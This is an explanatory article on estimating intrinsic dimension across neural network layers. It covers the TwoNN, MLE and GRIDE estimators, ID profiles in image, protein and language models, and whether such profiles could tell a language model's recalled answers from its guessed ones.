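# Intrinsic dimension across the layers of neural networks as a sign of recall or guessing

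## Intrinsic dimension, how it is estimated, and what recall and guessing mean

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. Researchers estimate it for the vectors that a neural network computes at each layer between its input and output, and they plot the estimates by layer in a curve called the ID profile. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that almost all such studies of image and language models report estimates that increase over the early layers and decrease over the later ones. More recently, some researchers have asked if these estimates also indicate whether a language model recalled an answer from its training or made it up.

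### Hidden states and their dimension

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, a modest-sized open model with 36 layers, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The length of that list is the ambient dimension. The model's designers fix this length for all inputs, so it doesn't show how the model has arranged them.

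A sheet of paper hanging in a room shows why the ID can be much lower. Locating a speck of ink in the room takes three coordinates, but locating it on the sheet takes two, and rolling the sheet up does not change this. The same holds for less tidy data. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, examined 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels and therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Only the lighting and two angles of the head varied, and they estimated an ID of 4.3. (They considered a value somewhat above three reasonable, since a flat picture does not capture a solid head in full.)

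ID differs from the number of principal components, a linear measure also called "dimensionality". Principal component analysis finds the straight axes along which the data vary most, and the analyst counts the axes needed to reach some share of the variance, often 80%. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call this count the embedding dimension. Their standard example is a ring, which has an ID of 1 because one angle is enough to locate any point on it. A flat ring spans two linear dimensions, though, and a warped one spans three or more. A layer that only bends its hidden states can therefore raise the number of principal components without changing the ID, so evidence about one quantity should not be taken as evidence about the other.

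Intrinsic dimension has an exact definition at a single point x. Let P(r) be the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of x. This probability grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a sheet, and r^d in d dimensions. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero. Researchers call this quantity local intrinsic dimension (LID) when they estimate it from the neighbours of x.

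The definition applies to a probability distribution rather than a list of points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite data set has no ID of its own, since a sufficiently wiggly curve can always pass through every point and make the data one-dimensional. Only the underlying set the points came from has an ID. An ID computed from 10,000 prompts is therefore an inference about the population of prompts the experimenter sampled, and a different sampling rule may give a different ID for the same network.

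### Estimating dimension from distances

The three estimators common in this literature all use the distances from a point to its near neighbours. TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only the distance to the nearest neighbour, r₁, and the distance to the second nearest, r₂. Their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁, is never below 1.

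Suppose that the points lie on a d-dimensional surface with the same density everywhere nearby. A ball of radius r on that surface has a volume proportional to r^d. The volume of the ball reaching out to the first neighbour is then proportional to r₁^d, and the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours to r₂^d − r₁^d. Facco and colleagues show that these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density of points. Call the shell's volume divided by the ball's R. The density cancels out of this ratio, and the probability that R stays below any given value is 1 − 1/(1 + R). Since R equals μ^d − 1, substitution gives the cumulative distribution of μ:

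F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The same result follows more quickly if we fix r₂, the distance to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. The chance that it lies closer than r₂/μ is the fraction of the ball's volume within that radius, (1/μ)^d.

The formula implies that half of all points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. This value is 1.41 on a two-dimensional sheet, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. They also leave the estimator with very small differences to measure, which is one reason estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.

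To turn observed ratios into an estimate, one can choose the d that makes them most probable. For n points the answer is n divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the ratios. Take three points with ratios 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095 and 0.182, which add up to 0.326, and so

d = 3 / 0.326 ≈ 9.2

Three points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased version with n − 1 in the numerator instead of n, which lowers the estimate to 2/0.326, or about 6.1. The paper's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22. With thousands of points, the difference between n and n − 1 is negligible and the interval is narrow.

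Facco and colleagues fit a straight line instead. If the formula for F holds, a plot of −log(1 − F) against log μ is a line through the origin with slope d. They discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can tilt the line badly. On 2,500 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the fit gave 2.01. On a heavy-tailed cloud whose true dimension was 20, it gave 22.16, compared with 6.05 when the outliers were left in.

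The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel is the older method, and it yields a value for each point separately. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the distances from x to its neighbours in increasing order, and let k be the number of neighbours used. Then

d(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + log(T_k/T₂) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))]

Levina and Bickel add that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 in their average removes the bias in large samples. With k = 2, the formula with k − 1 reduces to 1/log μ, and the three points in the example get local estimates of 20.5, 10.5 and 5.5. Estimates based on so few distances normally vary this much. Levina and Bickel calculate that the variance of a single point's estimate is about d²/(k − 3), so even at k = 20, a true dimension of 10 gives a standard deviation of 2.4. They estimated the dimension of the whole set by taking the ordinary mean over all points.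 MacKay and Ghahramani later recommended the harmonic mean, which again gives 9.2 in the example, compared with 12.2 for the ordinary mean.

These estimates assume that the density is roughly constant out to the farthest neighbour used. That is more likely to hold in small neighbourhoods, but noise distorts the estimate less in large ones. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, which has one free parameter and so a true ID of 1, and added a little random noise to each coordinate. TwoNN returned 2.99 because, at the distance of the second neighbour, it was measuring only the noise, which spreads the points in all three dimensions.

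Their remedy, the generalised ratios estimator or GRIDE, keeps the idea of a ratio but takes it between neighbours farther out, usually the k-th and the one half as far down the list. The 32nd and 16th neighbours are an example. A rough calculation conveys the principle. Moving from the 16th neighbour to the 32nd doubles the number of points enclosed, and in d dimensions a ball doubles its volume when its radius grows by a factor of 2^(1/d). If the distance grows by 7%, then d is about log 2 / log 1.07, or 10. The estimator proper uses the full probability density of the ratio μ = r_k / r_(k/2),

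f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k/2 − 1) / [B(k/2, k/2) · μ^((k − 1)d + 1)]

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. No closed formula exists for the best-fitting d, so a computer searches for it numerically. At k = 2 the density reduces to that of TwoNN.

The number k is the neighbourhood scale, but papers define it differently. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) follows the convention used here, in which k denotes the farther neighbour, and reports results at six scales from 16 to 512. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), k denotes the nearer neighbour and 2k the farther, so TwoNN corresponds to k = 1. There is also no fixed rule for choosing the scale. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows a sensible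 practice, computing the estimate at many scales and picking one from a range where it hardly changes. Two ID estimates may differ only because they were computed at different scales.

### A set of prompts, one answer, or one text

The estimators accept any cloud of points, and studies of language models use quite different clouds. Osman and colleagues run 10,000 passages through a model and keep only the hidden state of each passage's last token at every layer. In models of this type, each position draws only on itself and the positions before it, so the last token is the one whose hidden state can reflect the entire prompt. This gives an across-prompt estimate, with one number per layer for all 10,000 passages together. Because the estimate describes how the whole set spreads out, it cannot identify an individual answer as a guess. At most, it could show that recalled answers as a group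 differ from guessed answers as a group.

LID assigns a number to a single answer. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, generate 2,000 answers for each data set, take the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer, and apply the MLE to each answer with its 500 nearest neighbours. They hypothesize that true answers have lower LID than false ones. However, the neighbours are other answers in the collection, so the same hidden state would have a different LID in a different collection. The 500 neighbours are also a quarter of the data, so the estimate is not very local.

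A within-text estimate uses the token vectors of one text as the point cloud, so a passage of 300 tokens supplies 300 points and receives one ID. Tulchinskii and colleagues used such estimates in 2023 to detect machine-written text, which had a lower ID than human writing in their measurements. The sample size is the length of the text, which creates difficulties, and the method fails for short factual answers. An answer such as "Chicago" may be a single token, and a single point has no neighbours from which to estimate a dimension.

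### Recall, guessing and hallucination

Recall means producing an answer from an association stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Guessing means producing an answer without a stored association between the subject and that answer. Neither definition mentions truth. The examples below come from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, and, for the true guess, from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*

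| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Barack Obama was born in the city of *Honolulu* | Barack Obama was born in the city of *Chicago* |
| Guessed | Astrid Lindgren was born in *Sweden*, if the model goes only by the sound of the name | Brenda Johnston was born in the city of *Portland* |

Both Obama answers draw on a stored link between the man and a city. His name and Chicago occur together very often in the training text, and a model that follows this link when asked for his birthplace has recalled something, but its answer is wrong. A model could well have stored the birthplace of an author as famous as Lindgren. But a model with no information about her could guess "Sweden" from her name, and the answer would not show that it was a guess.

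Saynova and colleagues would class the Lindgren case as a heuristic, such as inferring a country from a name, rather than as random guesswork, where the model produces an answer of the right type but not a stable one. They test stability by rephrasing the question, and count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. Heuristics and random guesswork are both guesses on the definition above, since neither involves a stored link between the person and the place. But a heuristic gives the model a systematic basis for its answer, and the two may not affect the hidden states in the same way.

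Correctness is an unreliable sign of recall, though experimenters are often tempted to treat correct answers as recalled and wrong ones as guessed. Saynova and colleagues checked a widely used set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found 510 that probably rested on heuristics and 365 about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Cheang and colleagues divide wrong answers into false associations, which depend heavily on the subject's name, and unassociated answers, which do not. They measure this dependence by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and seeing how much the model's output changes. They do not divide correct answers this way, so lucky guesses are grouped with true recall.

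A hallucination, in ordinary usage, is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood, and mentions a common alternative definition that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A lucky guess is a hallucination only under the alternative definition. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it guessed three different dates, all wrong. A model that keeps guessing birthdays will be right about once in 365 attempts, but it will have recalled no more on those occasions than when it was wrong.

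A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to the missing words, and as known if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the weights lack the fact, since a model may hold the fact, fail to reach it, and guess. "Guess" has to describe how the model arrived at a particular answer, not what its weights contain.

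Recall in this sense also excludes reading, since a model can copy an answer from a passage in the prompt without having stored it. Yin and colleagues test both situations. Two of their four data sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, make the model answer from its weights. The other two, CoQA and TydiQA-GP, supply a text, so a difference between right and wrong answers there reflects reading comprehension more than recall. Separating recall from reading requires an explicit control. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) studies prompts in which a passage contradicts what a model may have learned, and repeats the questions without the passage to check whether the model had the knowledge. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) removes the documents on which its questions depend. By chance alone, six frontier models would then get about 3% of the answers right, nearly all on questions with two options.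 The models did better than chance on the two-option questions, which indicates that some of the apparent guesses were recalled.

### Probes, AUROC and the question to be tested

Much of the evidence on recall and guessing comes from probes rather than ID. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, such as correct or incorrect. It uses every coordinate of the hidden state and needs labelled examples. Yin and colleagues used 3,000 per data set to train a probe for comparison.

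The usual score for a probe or other detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the positives are three wrong answers with LIDs of 12, 10 and 7, and the negatives are two right answers with LIDs of 9 and 6. The wrong answer has the higher LID in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Using detectors from earlier work on one Llama model, Cheang and colleagues obtained about 0.86–0.93 when the false answers were unassociated guesses, but only 0.48–0.69 when they were false associations like Obama's birth in Chicago. An across-prompt ID has no AUROC because it doesn't give individual answers a score.

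The claim about ID needs its own evidence, because a probe can succeed when IDs are equal and fail when they differ. For example, two clouds of hidden states can have the same shape and dimension but sit in different parts of the space, so a probe separates them without error. A flat disc inside a solid ball has a different dimension from the ball, but no straight boundary divides the two.

To test whether intrinsic dimension (ID) at some layer differs between recalled and guessed answers when other factors are matched, an experimenter would need to sort answers by whether the model recalled or guessed them, not just by whether they are correct. Both groups should have the same proportion of true answers and the same number of prompts, and the prompts should match in length, how common their subjects are, and the variety of their final words. The experimenter should also use the same estimator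 at the same neighbourhood scale for both groups. With dozens of layers to compare, one will probably show a difference by chance, so the experimenter should choose the layer beforehand or confirm the result on new prompts.

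## How estimated dimension changes with depth in image and language models

### Image classifiers

The first systematic ID profiles came from networks that classify photographs. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to AlexNet and 13 networks from the VGG and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into about 1,000 categories. For each of the seven largest categories, the researchers passed 500 images through a network and estimated the ID at a selection of layers, then averaged the seven values. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at about 20–40% of the depth, then fell, often to around ten at the output. These networks had from 11 to 152 layers, yet their curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, a layer's position divided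 by the total number of layers.

TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so Ansuini and colleagues treat the peak values as lower bounds. They argue that the output needs about ten dimensions to tell 1,000 categories apart, because ten yes-or-no features allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. The measured output values fit this argument, but a single continuous direction could in principle hold many categories in a row, so ten is plausible but not a strict minimum.

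The profile comes from training. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the estimated ID stayed nearly flat from input to output. Ansuini and colleagues explain that random layers roughly preserve the distances between images, so the ID stays about as low as it was at the input. Training greatly raised the ID of the intermediate layers and lowered that of the last hidden layer. Layer width does not account for the rise, since the ID kept growing after the number of units per layer had begun to shrink.

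Principal component analysis did not show this difference, because the number of components needed to cover 90% of the variance followed a curve of the same general shape in the trained and random networks. At the last hidden layer of the trained VGG-16, that number was about 200, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The hidden states therefore seem to lie on a strongly curved surface.

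Ansuini and colleagues tested an explanation for the initial rise in estimated ID using a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because that network showed no such rise. They brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, which lowered the estimated ID of the input from about 13 to about 3. Brightness now varied so much more than anything else that an image's nearest neighbours were mostly images of similar brightness, so an estimator that relies on near neighbours measured little besides brightness. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of digits correctly, and its estimated ID now rose and then fell across the layers. The early layers had apparently removed the irrelevant differences in brightness, so the estimate again reflected the other directions in which the images varied.

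*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect in general terms. Multiplying one coordinate of a surface by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to one, and a network that shrinks this coordinate back will appear to add dimensions. On the paper's synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily with depth. The explanation is consistent with a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that the true ID cannot increase from layer to layer in most standard networks. An early rise in the estimate may reflect a change in the relative size of existing directions rather than new ones.

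### Accuracy and memorisation

Ansuini and colleagues also tested whether a network's ID at the end of the profile is related to its performance. They estimated the ID at each network's last hidden layer using about 2,000 training images from all the ImageNet categories. The values ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower values also had a lower top-5 error, the share of new images whose correct category is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

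This result is striking because the ID, computed from training images alone, still predicted errors on new ones. The correlation is across whole networks, which also differ in age, depth and design. A network with an ID of 12 makes fewer mistakes than one with an ID of 25, but this does not show that correctly classified images have a lower ID than misclassified ones within either network. The study did not compare them.

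In an experiment closer to the question of recall, Ansuini and colleagues also trained the same small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The network reached zero error on its training images, although the shuffled labels meant it could do no better than chance on new ones. The estimated ID, which had declined towards the output when the labels were correct, now grew considerably in the second half of the network and almost reached the ceiling set by the ten output units.

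A shuffled label is unrelated to what the picture looks like, so the network can only get it right by storing an association between the two. In the sense used here, all of its correct answers on the training images are recalled. This kind of recall went with a high ID, while learning a general rule went with a low one. But the comparison is between two networks trained on different labels, so it doesn't show that ID is higher when a single network recalls an answer than when it guesses. It also covers only one small architecture and a task in which similar-looking images constantly require different answers. Some facts are like this, such as birthdays, but many others are partly predictable, such as Astrid Lindgren's country of birth.

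### Protein and image transformers

Language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of nearly identical blocks in which the positions of a sequence exchange information. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues measured ID profiles in two families of transformers that learn without labels. ESM-2 models fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT models predict the next pixel of a picture. Every block in a model produces vectors of the same length, so changes in layer width cannot cause changes in ID.

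The researchers ran 25,299 proteins through ESM-2 and 90,000 ImageNet pictures through Image GPT. They averaged the token vectors of each sequence, so that each protein or picture became one point, and then estimated the ID with TwoNN. A separate check on an image classifier suggested that this averaging lowers the ID but leaves the shape of the profile much the same.

In both ESM-2 and Image GPT, the first peak in estimated dimension was higher in larger models, but the low point after it hardly changed with size. The ESM-2 estimate peaked within the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. In all three models, it then dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7 and rose again in the last layers. The Image GPT models, from smallest to largest, peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22 at roughly 40% of the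 depth. The two larger ones also had a second, shallower peak near the end.

Valeriani and colleagues tested which layers group their inputs by meaning. For each picture, they found the 30 nearest neighbours at a given layer and computed the share that belonged to the same category. With 300 categories of equal size, chance would give about 0.003. The share was highest at around 40% of the depth, where ID reaches its low point in the two larger models, and reached 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the three models. For proteins, they used ten neighbours and computed the share that were distant relatives, which have a similar structure but dissimilar sequences. This share rose during the ID peak, settled at about 0.8 on the plateau, and was 0.4 in the last hidden layer. They therefore recommend using the low point after the first peak to find the most informative layers, and others have since tried this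 on language models.

The profile formed in a definite order during training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the early peak was already present after 10,000 of 500,000 steps, when the rest of the curve still resembled an untrained network's. The plateau sank mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the curve changed only modestly after that. The largest Image GPT model developed similarly, and its second peak emerged later than its first.

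In preliminary tests on language models, Valeriani and colleagues used a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They found no comparable second peak in GPT-2 XL, but three peaks and two low points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In Llama 2, neighbours shared a sentiment most often at the first low point, about 30% of the way through the network.

### Language models

A later, fuller study of language, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), examined OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens each from books, from Wikipedia articles and from the Pile, a broad mixture of texts. The sequences could end anywhere, even mid-sentence. The researchers kept the last token's hidden state at every layer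 and computed across-prompt estimates with GRIDE on batches of 10,000 sequences, choosing neighbourhood scales at which the estimate had levelled off.

All the estimates were in the tens, and all five models had a clear peak. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output was usually lower, though in OLMo it was as high as the first. Repeating part of the experiment on Pythia and OPT with 128-token sequences gave very similar results.

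To find out what the peak depends on, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection and cut new sequences from the shuffled text. The estimated ID of these sequences stayed low through all the layers. Shuffling doesn't change how often each word appears, so sequences end in common and rare words at about the same rates as before. A difference in final words is therefore unlikely to explain why the peak collapsed. The peak seems to depend on the text being coherent.

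Scrambling removes both grammar and meaning, though, and produces text unlike anything the models saw in training, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes matters. It also provides little basis for predictions about guessing, because a question that a model cannot answer is usually as grammatical and coherent as one that it can. For example, the prompts about Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston differ only in the name.

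Cheng and colleagues then asked how the layers at the peak relate to the input. They used a measure called information imbalance. For each sequence, one finds its nearest neighbour at layer A and looks up how far down the list of neighbours that same sequence stands at layer B. With N sequences,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank at layer B

A value near 0 means that neighbours at layer A are also neighbours at layer B, and a value near 1 means that they are no closer at layer B than randomly chosen sequences. With 10,000 sequences, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1, and random ranks average about 5,000 and give 1. The imbalance from each layer to the first was highest around the ID peak in the three models that Cheng and colleagues plot in most detail. Sequences that were close together at the peak were far apart at the input, so the layers around the peak group sequences differently from the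 input layer.

Grammatical and semantic information seem to become easier to extract around the peak in dimension. Cheng and colleagues trained probes to detect these properties of sentences, and the probes went from doing poorly to doing fairly well at roughly the layers where dimension peaked. Classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also began to work there. The hidden states at one model's peak could predict those at another's. Models whose peak began earlier were better at predicting text, but this finding rests on very few models and is suggestive at most.

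Valeriani and colleagues conclude that a model processes meaning at the low point after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues place this processing at the peak itself. The disagreement is arguably smaller than it sounds. A probe can extract a property once the hidden states contain it in usable form, whereas the neighbour test succeeds only when that property dominates the distances between points. A property could easily become available during the peak and dominate later, when other variation has shrunk. This would also fit the protein results, in which the share of related neighbours grew throughout the peak and levelled off after it.

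*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compares the intrinsic dimension of a model's layers with how well each layer predicts brain activity in people exposed to language, and finds a strong correspondence. The researchers attribute this mainly to the way models compose meaning from parts, and less to next-word prediction. They also find that the first phase of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues.

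### Newer models and controlled sentences

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, repeated the basic measurement on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They took 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words, split them into five sets of 10,000, and applied TwoNN to the last-token hidden states. All six models had a peak in their middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another late in the network. The mid-layer peak therefore doesn't depend on using GRIDE or on sequences of 20 tokens. (Later work asks whether the late peak is an artefact of the words on which the sequences end.)

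Small models also have low IDs. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found IDs of 1–3% of the ambient dimension. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, the size used in the smallest GPT-2 model, that is roughly 8 to 23 dimensions.

The more informative part of the work by Baroni and colleagues is a set of controlled comparisons. They generated 50,000 pairs of sentences, each sentence made of four short clauses. The two sentences in a pair were identical except that one joined its clauses with "and" and the other with "that". "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" lists two events, whereas with "that" the second clause becomes what the blacksmith is babbling. In all six models, the ID curves for the two kinds of sentence overlapped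 at first and then separated, in most cases at or just before the mid-layer peak. From there on, the sentences with "that" had the higher ID.

The separation was weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two. Other contrasts affected other layers. Sentences in which a clause interrupts the main one, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher ID than equivalents without the interruption, but mostly before the peak. After the peak, the two curves merged or their order reversed. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones across most of the network, and for both kinds the curve tended to slope downwards instead of forming the usual hump. Baroni and colleagues suspect the slope came from the greater variety of final words in that data set.

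ID also varied with text length. It was highest for the 100-word sequences, followed by the four-clause sentences of about 18 words. The sets of 8-word and 13-word sentences had the lowest IDs, at similar levels, although the 13-word set also had fewer sentences, which may have lowered its estimate. The level of a model's ID profile, and sometimes its shape, therefore depends on the input text.

### Stability across texts and training

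The strongest numerical evidence for stability comes from a different measure. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) studied the feed-forward part of each layer, which expands a token's vector into a much longer one and then projects it back. Kim collected about 100,000 of these longer vectors per layer and counted the principal components needed to reconstruct them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In 76% of the 58 models, the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available components than the outer thirds did.

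Kim repeated the measurement for one model, Qwen3-8B, on five English text collections and one Chinese one. The layer profiles from any two collections had a correlation of at least 0.94. Training appears to produce the shape, since a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the components on average and had no bulge in the middle. Further training after pretraining, on instructions, code or mathematics, changed the unevenness of the profile by at most 10%.

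These results do not carry over directly to TwoNN. Kim counts linear directions, uses vectors from inside the feed-forward part instead of the hidden states between layers, and includes every token of running text instead of one per prompt. Llama 3, Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 are among the exceptions to Kim's pattern, but Cheng and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues between them found a mid-layer peak in models from all three families using nearest-neighbour estimators. The two measures evidently capture different properties, so a correlation of 0.94 for one does not show that the other is equally stable.

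Two ID profiles can also be highly correlated but differ in level. Suppose one set of prompts gives IDs of 6, 12, 15 and 9 at four layers, and another gives 9, 18, 22.5 and 13.5. The second profile is 50% higher at every layer, but the correlation is exactly 1. In Kim's data, Chinese text caused a similar shift on a small scale. It raised the share of components needed by about 0.064 nearly uniformly across the layers. If recalled and guessed answers differ in the level of the curve, correlating the curves will not reveal that difference.

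Evidence on training that does use TwoNN comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks and sends a token through only a few of them. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 token vectors from held-out text at each layer of two such models. In the model with 3.4 billion parameters, the ID rose from 2.1 after the first of 12 layers to 14.1 after the seventh, and ended at 10.0. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 2.1 to 15.0 after the ninth of 16 layers and ended at 10.4. They also followed a separate 8-billion-parameter model through training:

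| Layer | ID at 2,000 steps | ID at 10,000 steps | ID at 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Across all 16 layers, the values at 2,000 and 20,000 steps have a correlation of about 0.97, so the rise and fall were already in place a tenth of the way through this training run. Cheng and colleagues found that the pattern developed more gradually in Pythia, with the ID growing and the peak sharpening as training went on. But their estimates use one last-token vector per sequence, and the two studies cover different stretches of training, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

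Wang and colleagues used the profile to give sub-networks in later layers, where the ID is higher, more capacity than those in early layers. With the same overall budget, the smaller model reached a validation loss of 2.223, compared with 2.231 for the better of two uniform designs and 2.242 for the reverse arrangement. Lower is better, and repeated runs of a baseline model varied by about 0.001. The designs ranked in the same order in the larger model. This suggests that the profile reflects a lasting difference between the layers. But the design divided the network into only two zones, so any rule that favours later layers would have done as well, whether or not it used ID.

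### Implications for recall

ID also rises and falls across layers on arbitrary fragments of Wikipedia that contain no question, so the same shape on a set of factual questions is not in itself a sign of recall. In one model the shape appeared very early in training, when the model had presumably stored far fewer facts than it would later. An estimate on ordinary text also reflects both recall and other processing. Predicting the next word takes a stored fact when a fragment stops just before someone's birthplace, but little more than grammar when it stops before "the".

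The profile does change with the input, however. Scrambled text nearly removes the peak, and replacing "and" with "that" shifts the curve in all six models tested. So recalled and guessed answers could well produce different IDs at some layers, even if both curves rise and fall in the same way.

It is also unclear whether recalled or guessed answers should have the higher ID. In image classifiers, low last-layer ID is linked to accuracy, which may suggest that correct, recalled answers should have lower ID. The shuffled-label experiment suggests the opposite, because the network that relied entirely on stored associations had the higher ID. A model that guesses by a heuristic applies a general rule, as the network trained on correct labels does, so its guesses might have the lower ID. Neither experiment compared individual answers, so neither prediction has much support, and a difference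 in either direction should not be treated as one that the image results had predicted.

The sentence pairs of Baroni and colleagues are a better model for a test of recall. An experimenter could use a template such as "[name] was born in the city of" and change only the name, with one group of people whose birthplace the model has stored and another group whose birthplace it has not. The prompts would then have the same structure and final word, and the experimenter could select names with the same number of tokens. It would be harder to match how common the names are, since models tend to store facts about people who appear often in their training text. The effect might also be small. Baroni and colleagues found little or no difference between "and" and "that" in two-clause sentences, even with 10,000 sentences in each group, and those sentences were about as long as the template, which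 has eight words with "Barack Obama" filled in.

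## Whether the estimates measure dimension at all

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the quantity ID estimators target cannot increase from one layer of a network to the next. They accept the measurements, but conclude that a rising ID profile must reflect something other than the gain in hidden-state dimensions it appears to show.

### The Lipschitz argument

The argument starts from a property of the layers. A map f is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor L, so that for every pair of points x and y

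‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

The factor can be huge but must be finite. Linear and convolutional layers with finite weights meet this condition, as do pooling, normalisation and the usual activation functions. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, so most networks are Lipschitz.

Such a map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. It sends every point within r of x to a point within L·r of f(x), so the ball of radius L·r around f(x) holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the probability within r of x grows like r^d, then the probability within r of f(x) is at least about (r/L)^d, whose logarithm is d log r − d log L. The definition of dimension divides this by log r and lets r shrink to zero. The term with L vanishes because log L is fixed while log r grows in size without limit, so the new dimension is at most d. A layer can still lower the dimension, for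 instance by squashing a sheet onto a line.

Schulte and Rügamer prove their result for the pointwise dimension, which the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all target, and for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition. The proof also holds if each category of image lies on its own separate surface, because it applies to each surface in turn. In ResNet-34, the estimates for single ImageNet categories rise too. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates fail even as relative comparisons between layers.

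ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two points, so it should not raise the dimension of the data. Yet *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU steps multiplied the estimated dimension by 1.16 (± 0.19) in two image classifiers.

### A strip that appears to gain a dimension

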